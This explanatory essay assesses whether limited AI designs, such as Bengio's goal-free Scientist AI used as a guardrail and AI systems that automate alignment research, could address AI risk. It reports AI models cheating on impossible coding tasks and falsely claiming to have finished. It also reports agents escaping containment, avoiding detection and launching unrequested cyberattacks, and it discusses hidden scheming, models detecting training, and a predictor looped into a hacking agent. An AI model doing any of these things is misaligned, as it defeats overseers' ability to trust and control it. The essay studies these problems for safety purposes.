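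Better security could help with the larger problem by preventing thieves from copying a careful developer's most powerful models and, as Christiano suggested, by using up "free energy" that a runaway AI would exploit. But it wouldn't stop a reckless developer from training a dangerous AI on its own computers.

To pass the relevance test, a security AI would have to help defenders get ahead of attackers and stay ahead, even as other developers' models improve. It would also have to protect the systems that determine what happens with AI, such as the computers that store model weights, and perhaps the chips and monitoring equipment that would be used to enforce an agreement between countries. A model that patched every bank's software but left those systems vulnerable would be irrelevant in Yudkowsky's sense, even though it would be very useful.

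## Would an AI that only predicts and explains be relevant?

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build an AI that understands as much as possible about everything, including people, but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain what people have observed and estimate how likely things are, but take no actions. They propose using it to speed up science, screen the actions of other AI systems, and help people build superintelligence safely.

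### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes the things people observe, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is right.

The world model keeps many theories at once. Each theory's weight is proportional to

2⁻ᴸ × (probability of the data if the theory is true),

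where L is the theory's length in bits. Short theories that fit the data therefore get the most weight.

Suppose bees are dying, and the two possible explanations are a parasite and a pesticide. The pesticide theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the parasite theory's weight. But the data are 12 times as likely under the pesticide theory, so it ends up with three times the weight, or 75 per cent to 25. You then ask whether banning the pesticide would save the bees. If the chance is 90 per cent under the pesticide theory and 10 per cent under the parasite theory, the answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. An ordinary neural network might use only the pesticide theory and answer 90 per cent.

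Nobody can add up every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the result. The world model could supply most of its training examples. The rules of the board game Go, for instance, fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on games a computer generates from those rules. Bengio and colleagues hope to train the inference machine the same way, using theories about the real world.

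Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from a language model. It would try to explain why someone wrote the text, rather than learn to write more like it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company said so, and the AI would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

### Keeping goals out

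In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have few ways to affect the world, because it could only output probabilities. Several features of the design would help to keep it from acquiring goals:

- *Fixed data.* Training rewards the AI for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit organization that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, calls this "consequence invariance".
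- *One right answer.* Given the data and the initial weights, each question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained AI couldn't pick an answer for its effects. But if a question assumes something impossible, any probability is consistent with the rules, and the designers would have to reject the question.
- *No memory.* The AI answers every question afresh, so it can't carry a plan from one question to the next.
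- *Imagined isolation.* People can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.
- *Short theories.* A hidden agenda would make a theory longer. Ten extra bits would divide its initial weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The number makes the last argument look stronger than it is. The world contains people who scheme, so an accurate theory of the world must already describe scheming. Adding a hidden agenda that uses that description might take only a few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues agree that this danger needs more research.

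### Can a good predictor avoid becoming an agent?

To predict what a politician or a rival AI will do, Scientist AI would have to model agents that plan and deceive. In this respect it is the opposite of a behaviorist genie, which stays safe partly by having little information about minds. A critic could worry that an AI with detailed models of agents will start to behave like an agent.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. A detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal. Bengio and colleagues think an AI learns to pursue goals mainly because developers train it to imitate people or reward it for the effects of its answers. They would train their predictor in neither way.

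They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The harms they consider are ones that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, so a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many questions in a coordinated way. They group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

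R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple algebra and nobody has measured R or C, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small. R is plausibly small, since few random networks could carry out a complicated plot. C is harder to judge, because training might make dangerous predictors much more common if the best way to predict clever agents is to develop machinery for planning.

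Bengio and colleagues propose making hidden scheming easier to notice by having the AI give its reasons in ordinary sentences. An Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, as a mathematician might judge a conjecture by checking the steps of a proof sketch. Scheming would then have to either show up in these explanations or cause many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still contain beliefs that the explanations leave out.

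Even a predictor with no goals can become an agent if somebody writes a simple program that runs it in a loop. The program could query the predictor for what a skilled hacker would do next to break into a certain network, carry out that step, feed the result back, and repeat. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this danger. It recommends having another copy of Scientist AI check every question and answer and block the harmful ones, and using laws and security measures to protect the system.

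The check might stop ordinary users, but anyone who stole the model could remove it. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. A developer would therefore have to guard a very capable Scientist AI almost as carefully as a very capable agent.

### What LawZero has built

In the short term, the 2025 plan is to adapt an existing language model to judge whether a request is risky. In the long term, the plan is to train Scientist AI from scratch so that it doesn't inherit a language model's tendency to imitate people. Researchers might use GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to produce many different answers, each with a probability proportional to how good it is. By early 2025, they had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

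LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and was still building the system in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper sets out what a program must do to separate facts from claims in the training text, but gives no finished algorithm. This is a large gap, because the program would have to process an enormous amount of text, and the predictor would accept as true any claim the program wrongly marked as fact.

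LawZero also lists experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances, called dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained. The question matters for spotting an AI that behaves well only during training, but the experiments don't test whether Scientist AI would work.

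### Speeding up science

Bengio and colleagues think science needs very little agency. Scientist AI would propose theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish them. People would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data.

The AI would choose between experiments by calculating how much uncertainty each one is likely to remove. Suppose the parasite and pesticide theories are equally likely, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. If bees in a hive moved away from farmland have a 90 per cent chance of recovering under the pesticide theory and a 10 per cent chance under the parasite theory, moving the hive removes 0.53 bits on average. An experiment with chances of 60 and 40 per cent removes only 0.03 bits on average, so moving the hive is about 18 times as informative.

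Developers could also use Scientist AI to train systems limited to one science. The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025, and LawZero (2025) named drug discovery as one possible use.

These achievements would be valuable, but most would fail the relevance test because new medicines and better crops don't change who builds dangerous AI. Even a project that could be pivotal, such as uploading researchers, would have to wait for slow experiments.

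Bengio and colleagues suggest that countries may find it easier to agree to restrict powerful agents if people can get many of AI's benefits, including those to science, without building them. Scientist AI would then be indirectly relevant if it made possible an agreement that would otherwise have failed. But it would have to offer enough of what people want from agents, and companies already sell agents that write software and do research.

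### Screening an agent's actions

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch on a company's computers. Scientist AI estimates the probability that this will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the patch if

P(harm | action, situation, data) > C,

where C is now the highest risk the company will accept. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the action is good, the decision rule for relying on an AI's output gives a C of about 0.1 per cent.

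In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, so that it doesn't block every answer just because the world is already dangerous.

A strict threshold stops more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a person spends five minutes reviewing each action that the guardrail blocks. The error rates here are invented:

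| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 99% | 80% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 1% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous actions missed per day | 0.1 | 2 |
| False alarms per day | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Time to review false alarms | 833 hours | 8 hours |

With the strict threshold, the company needs about 100 full-time reviewers, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to approve everything. The company could do without reviewers by cancelling every blocked action, but an agent would then complete a job with 100 harmless steps without a false alarm only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With the loose threshold, it would do so 99 per cent of the time, but about two dangerous actions would get through every day.

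### How cautious should the guardrail be?

The guardrail's estimate of harm could also be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to put an upper limit on the true risk when nobody knows which theory is right. It compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. That person may be outvoted if the committee decides by vote. If the committee always follows its most worried member instead, it never underestimates the danger, but it may never approve anything.

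The compromise is for the guardrail to use the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

For the software patch, the theories might be these:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm |
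|---|---|---|
| The patch works as planned | 70% | 0.1% |
| The patch crashes some computers | 25% | 2% |
| The patch lets attackers in | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is about 2.6 per cent. If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops the last theory, because its 5 per cent share is less than a tenth of the total, and estimates the risk at 2 per cent. If α is 0.04, it keeps that theory and estimates the risk at 40 per cent. A company with a risk threshold of 5 per cent would install the patch in the first case and block it in the second.

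Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guardrail's estimate will never be below the true risk. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 1 per cent and you want to be 95 per cent sure, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005.

The guarantee requires much more caution if the true theory is complicated. If each extra bit halves a theory's initial weight, a 100-bit theory starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and a realistic theory of the world would be far longer. To be sure of keeping the true theory, the guardrail would also have to keep theories that predict harm until the evidence against them was overwhelming. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They also need faster ways to find the most cautious plausible theory, and a way to stop an agent from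 learning which harmful actions the guardrail underestimates.

They tried the method in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a certain limit set off an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent often died. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

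The agent often died even with a guardrail that used the true theory, when the threshold allowed a 10 per cent risk on each turn. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times leads to at least one disaster 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a million actions, a company would have to limit the risk of each action to about one in a hundred million. Few estimates of harm are accurate enough to support such a limit.

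### Who would use the guardrail?

The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) supports this requirement with a proof that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI. For example, somebody could write a request in a code that the agent can break but the filter can't. But the same paper raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail is as capable and costs about as much to run.

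One reason to doubt that it would be relevant is that companies want AI to do things for them, which an AI that only predicts can't do. They would have to pay for it as well as for a system that acts. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said he hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for using it to train a system on the scale of the leading models.

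A guardrail protects people only from the agents it checks. Recall the ten developers who each have a 5 per cent chance of a fatal failure, and suppose a guardrail cuts that chance to 0.5 per cent:

| Developers with the guardrail | Chance of at least one fatal failure |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 5% |

Screening therefore depends on wide adoption more than the other uses do. A guardrail would be relevant if nearly every developer installed it, because it would make AI less dangerous in general. If only careful developers installed it, it would mostly protect people from the agents that were already the least dangerous.

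Adoption looks difficult but possible. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still prefer agents, and says his technical method needs strong governance alongside it. But the laboratories now have more reason to want a guardrail. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. To prevent a similar attack, a guardrail would have to detect that many actions by different agents belong to one plan, even if each action looks harmless.

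### Helping to design stronger AI

An AI that only predicts and explains could also help people build safe superintelligence. An honest predictor would have no reason to give the new system goals that suit the predictor, as an untrusted agent might. Developers could ask it how likely each proposed design is to escape control, and which experiment would best test its answer.

This use is the most directly relevant of the three, and it doesn't need every developer to adopt Scientist AI. A single careful developer might use it to build an aligned AI that could carry out a pivotal act. But Scientist AI would have to meet Yudkowsky's other condition, that it be easier to build safely than the easiest AI that could carry out a pivotal act itself. That is hard to judge while Scientist AI's long-term training method is untested at scale. Scientist AI would also have to be ready before a less careful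 developer built a superintelligence.

Honesty might not be enough either. The 2026 theorem compares the predictor with the best conclusions anyone could draw from its data, but does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognize a danger. This is a serious limitation for questions about an AI unlike any that people have built. With little evidence, a perfectly honest predictor might assign a 30 per cent probability to a new design killing everyone. Developers would have good reason not to build it, but they would still need to find a better design.

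## Would an AI that does safety research be relevant?

Finding a better design is research, and AI systems already do parts of it, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and reporting the results. If they could do safety research as well as the best human researchers but much faster, a careful developer might learn how to build very capable AI safely before a careless one built it anyway.

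Many researchers consider doing safety research the most plausible way for a limited AI to be relevant. It produces knowledge, which people can read, test and share, and it doesn't require anyone to seize power or destroy other people's chips. The objection that one more useful thing adds little to the many that already exist mostly doesn't apply, because safety research works directly on the problem.

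### The case for automating safety research

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that AI will become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI systems to begin with small contributions, suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing improvements. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields, which would leave it little time to help with alignment.

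Christiano doesn't claim that this solves the problem, since AI systems might fail to solve alignment just as people might. He had also written that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. When Shah questioned this claim in a comment, Christiano withdrew it and said only that AI's contribution might be large compared with people's.

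In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets a more exact target, an "alignment MVP", which is AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The term comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to finish sooner. If they couldn't, an alignment MVP might make it possible. They could keep checking the AI's work and step in when they saw a problem, so they wouldn't have to hand the research over completely.

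An alignment MVP would do roughly the same job as Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers, without the need for brain scanning. But uploaded people would probably start with human values, while developers would need another reason to trust an AI's work.

Carlsmith's test is also easier to pass than Yudkowsky's, which compares an AI with the easiest one that could carry out a pivotal act. An alignment MVP could be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence but still harder than a task AI built to carry out one pivotal order.

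### A race between safety and danger

Better AI can speed up both capability research, which makes AI more powerful, and safety research. Carlsmith is most afraid that AI will take over capability research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

A simple model shows what automation has to achieve. Suppose safety needs S more years of work at today's pace, and dangerous AI is C years away at today's pace. AI then multiplies the pace of safety research by a and the pace of capability research by b. Safety is ready after S/a years and danger arrives after C/b years, so safety comes first only if

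S/a < C/b, which is the same as a/b > S/C.

With S = 10 and C = 5, AI has to speed up safety research more than twice as much as capability research:

| Safety speed-up (a) | Capability speed-up (b) | Safety is ready after | Danger arrives after | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | None |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 1.25 years |
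| 10 | 4 | 1 year | 1.25 years | None |

The last column shows how long developers would have to hold back dangerous AI while safety research continued at its faster pace. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, safety still comes too late, but the delay needed falls from five years to 15 months. Carlsmith similarly expects automated safety research to make long pauses less necessary, though he still considers extra time extremely valuable. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a system would be more likely to last 15 months than five years.

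It also matters how early AI starts to help. Suppose both kinds of research continue at today's pace for four years. Six years of safety work then remain, but danger is only one year away, so a/b has to exceed 6 instead of 2. An AI that is a mediocre researcher today may therefore be more valuable than an excellent one that arrives a few months before the danger, which is why Christiano's claim that AI will be useful early is so important.

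Nobody knows the value of S. Christiano thinks people have spent so little effort on alignment that they mostly can't tell how hard it is. If S were 3 and C were 5, equal speed-ups would be enough. But if alignment depends on an insight that more work doesn't bring closer, dividing S by a makes no sense, and even a huge number of AI researchers might not help.

### Why safety research may be harder to speed up

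AI is easiest to train and use when people can tell whether its work is good. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it:

- *"Number go up"* research has a score, and people check whether it improved.
- *Normal science*, such as biology, requires more judgement, but experiments eventually settle many disagreements.
- *Conceptual research*, such as philosophy, gives people little to go on except thought and argument.

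Capability researchers can measure their progress with many scores, and safety researchers have some too, such as how often a model deceives its users. But developers also have to judge whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones, and they can't safely find out by trying it.

This difference could determine whether safety research is finished before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that improving scores makes up 70 per cent of capability research and 40 per cent of safety research, and that AI does this part ten times faster but speeds up nothing else. Capability research then speeds up by 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7 times, and safety research by 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times. If safety would have taken 10 years without this help (S = 10) and danger would have arrived in 5 (C = 5), safety now takes 6.4 years and danger arrives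 in 1.9. Both kinds of research are faster, but safety now takes more than three times as long as danger takes to arrive, up from twice as long.

Companies have good reasons to look for better ways of judging AI's work. They want AI to design products, plan business strategies and find cancer treatments, all of which are hard to judge, and better methods might also help with safety. But while a company can try again after a mistake ruins a training run, it may not get another chance if a mistake leads it to release a dangerous AI.

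Carlsmith proposes automating experimental safety research first, because people are fairly good at judging it, and then using it to improve the checks on conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. If a method helps people get correct answers in a subject they can't judge for themselves, it might help with alignment too.

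### Mistakes that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that such checks will be good enough. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. They imagine a series of AI generations, each helping people decide whether the next is safe. People base that decision on an assessment that combines many pieces of research.

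They argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if every AI involved did its honest best. Training AI on people's approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An AI doing safety research might, for instance, name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

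Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose people initially think a new AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the AI is safe become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and readers still think there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. If the chance that the AI is dangerous is 0.1 per cent when the theory is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5 per cent. This is about fifty times higher than if the theory were certain, even though none of the papers contains an experimental mistake. Using AIs as researchers makes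 the problem worse because thousands of copies of one model may share the same blind spot.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. They would score the new studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check a handful of studies closely instead of skimming thousands, though the new studies might still repeat a mistaken theory from the old ones.

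Human research also has these problems. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without serious harm. The argument that automated safety research is more dangerous than human safety research therefore depends on how much worse AI's hidden mistakes are than those of humans, and nobody has measured that for the hardest questions.

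Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence about the obvious mistakes from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can usually catch this now, but it would be harder if they didn't know the task was impossible.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

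Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested what AI can do, both using mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the model had failures to fix and a score to improve, while in the other it worked on open research questions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to retrain a small language model to show the fault less often.

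Each AI researcher worked in a loop:

1. It read a survey of earlier work and the results of the other four.
2. It proposed a method and described it in a short paper.
3. Another AI checked that the code followed the rules. The method could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test questions.
4. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program tested the model and reported the score.

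The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on three to five tests. If a method raised a model from 60 to 80 per cent on a test, it closed half the gap to a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

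Scores rose for all ten faults. The best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the AI researchers had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues gave the AI researchers only one test to improve on, the results did not generalize this way.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

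This result is less impressive than it sounds because the people could not see how their ideas scored and improve them, while the AI researchers could choose from about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random error in their scores would typically put the top score more than two standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, let AI find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

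The AI researchers also didn't need people to tell them where to start. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that began with a human idea. But most of their ideas were not very original. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own better answers, an approach based on earlier research.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is close to what Carlsmith and Christiano have in mind, with one AI helping to align its successor. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on that kind of audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

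These experiments show that AI can make a useful part of safety research much faster and cheaper. An AI researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour. But an AI researcher can only fix faults that somebody has found and learned to measure. The most dangerous faults might appear only in more capable models, or only when a model works on something for days. Testing for those would take much longer than half an hour, so Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

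### AI researchers with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the conference.

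For each question, the AI had six days and $3,000 of computing for its own reasoning, plus more for experiments. It could use the web, rent chips and send its drafts to AI reviewers. Researchers who had written the original papers graded its two papers on a scale from 1 to 6, gave them a 2 and a 1, and rejected both.

The AI handled the engineering well. It searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the study that it would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Its first ideas were also sensible, and the human authors recognized some of their own early approaches among them.

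When those ideas didn't work, the AI stopped exploring too soon. In the study of personalities, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other study, it tried a few ways of detecting unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that type would work. The same error in a safety assessment would be to test an AI for a few kinds of dangerous behaviour, find none, and conclude that it is safe.

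AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the AI responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and never abandoned its approach. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model spent the money in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

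Two research questions are too few to show what AI can do in general. The human graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They plan to repeat the test with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.

Even so, the two studies are consistent. The same model could improve a score over many attempts, but couldn't tell when a whole project needed a new direction. In terms of the race, *a* may already be large for safety work that can be measured, but close to 1 for deciding what to measure. Capability research also needs that kind of judgement, so *b* may be smaller than the most impressive demonstrations suggest.

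### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that evidence from inside AI companies is needed. The companies' own figures are therefore important, but outsiders can't easily check them.

Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the model doesn't mention this.

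These figures are all self-reported, and none measures a or b. People may overestimate how much an AI helps them, and four times as much output is not necessarily four times as much progress. The Next Web reports that the people who review code have become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it. AI would have to take over at least three-quarters of the work to make research as a whole go four times faster, even if it did its share instantly.

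The poll also gives a single figure for research staff. Telling whether safety research is catching up with capability research would take a separate figure for each, because a fourfold speed-up of both would leave safety proportionally as far behind as before.

According to gentic.news, Anthropic also compared its models' judgement with people's about what to do next in a research session. Its best model's choice beat the human one 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This does not contradict Kirgis and colleagues, because choosing a good next step is different from realizing that the last hundred steps were unproductive. Anthropic says people's remaining advantage is in recognizing dead ends and choosing important problems.

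### Is such a system still limited?

An AI that does safety research has far more freedom than an oracle. It writes programs, runs them and changes other AI models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had access to the open web, an email account and their own computer. One of them saved a secret access token in its project files by mistake.

Developers can still limit what such an AI may do. Chen and colleagues allowed each method half an hour of training on one chip, had another AI approve the code, and used the operating system to block access to the hidden test. In one trial they also removed internet access, and as far as they could tell, the results were no worse. A single trial proves little, but it suggests that some restrictions barely affect performance. Under these conditions, an AI researcher is a task AI with a narrow job and a fixed budget.

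A limit on subject matter would be much harder to keep. An AI can't study deception in language models without knowing how deception works, and it also has to understand how developers train, test and monitor AI, so it couldn't be anything like a behaviorist genie.

It would also be difficult to allow safety research but not capability research, because they use many of the same skills. Anthropic limited how well its model Fable 5 can do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use the company's strongest model for their study, even though one of their questions came from researchers at the AI Security Institute.

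Some people argue that any AI able to do science as well as top researchers would be dangerous by default. They say such an AI must make long-term plans and understand its own situation, and that an AI like that will want power. Carlsmith doubts this. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but each AI could work on a short task, such as finding out what one part of a neural network does, without caring about that goal. An AI that already had dangerous aims might sabotage its research, so developers would need stricter checks than they need for honest mistakes.

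The experiments support Carlsmith for short, measurable tasks but are less reassuring about open questions. The AI in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed because it lost track of its time and instructions, gave up on ambitious ideas too early and didn't change its plan when the plan stopped working. Developers who correct those weaknesses will make the AI better at research, but also at pursuing any other difficult goal over a long period.

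Christiano hoped AI might become superhuman at research before it became superhuman at manipulating people, though he said the reverse could easily happen. By 2026, AI could already out-persuade elite debaters in short written conversations, but Claude Opus 4.8 could not write an acceptable conference paper on either of two questions. This weakens his hope only slightly, because AI has also become excellent at mathematics.

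Developers could avoid much of the danger by giving AI only the measurable work and leaving the judgement to people, but people would then limit the speed of safety research. If they kept a fifth of the work, the safety speedup a could never exceed 5, however fast the AI was. With S = 10 and C = 5, safety would come first only if capability research sped up by less than 2.5 times. A company that carefully reviewed its AI's safety research, but let AI do capability research with little supervision, could therefore finish the capability research first even if its AI was excellent at safety research.

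## Does a limited AI matter if others can build unrestricted ones?

A developer who checks everything an AI does will usually work more slowly and pay more than one who doesn't. Most other restrictions also have drawbacks. Even if a limited AI works as intended, people may prefer an unrestricted one because it is cheaper or does more.

A reader commented on Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* that Yudkowsky generally held himself to too high a standard, but that here his standard should be much higher. If a safe AI costs ten times as much as an unsafe one that does the same work, it doesn't resolve the larger problem unless people coordinate very well to keep the unsafe one out of use. The reader therefore wanted safe systems that could acquire resources, produce things and influence politics nearly as effectively as any unsafe system built with the same technology.

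Surviving copies of the comment are unsigned, but it is probably Christiano's. He made a similar argument in a December 2015 exchange with Yudkowsky. The reply below the comment is presumably Yudkowsky's, since its writer was revising that group of entries. He agreed that the definition of a relevant limited AI depends on how fast AI improves, and promised to say so in the entry.

### How large a cost penalty is too large?

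The cost penalty is how much more a safe system costs than an unsafe one that does the same work. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay that also appears to be Christiano's, measures a system's efficiency as the cost of the cheapest possible system divided by its own cost, so a system that costs ten times as much as the cheapest is 10 per cent efficient. The essay measures safety as the share of a system's output that goes to its user rather than to some other goal.

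Somebody might knowingly choose an unsafe AI if it leaves them with more than a safe one would. Suppose an unsafe system produces $100 worth of goods and diverts half to its own ends, leaving the user with $50. A perfectly safe system that is 10 per cent as efficient produces $10, so a selfish user prefers the unsafe one. If the safe system were 90 per cent as efficient, it would produce $90, and the same user would choose it even without a law or treaty requiring it.

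A large penalty also becomes more serious over time, because people can reinvest what they earn. The essay estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity could multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Suppose investments run by unsafe AI start as 1 per cent of the world's wealth and grow by 50 per cent a year, while ordinary investments grow by 5 per cent. The unsafe investments would make up 26 per cent after ten years and 68 per cent after fifteen. With growth of 5.5 per cent a year, they would make up only about 1.05 per cent after ten years.

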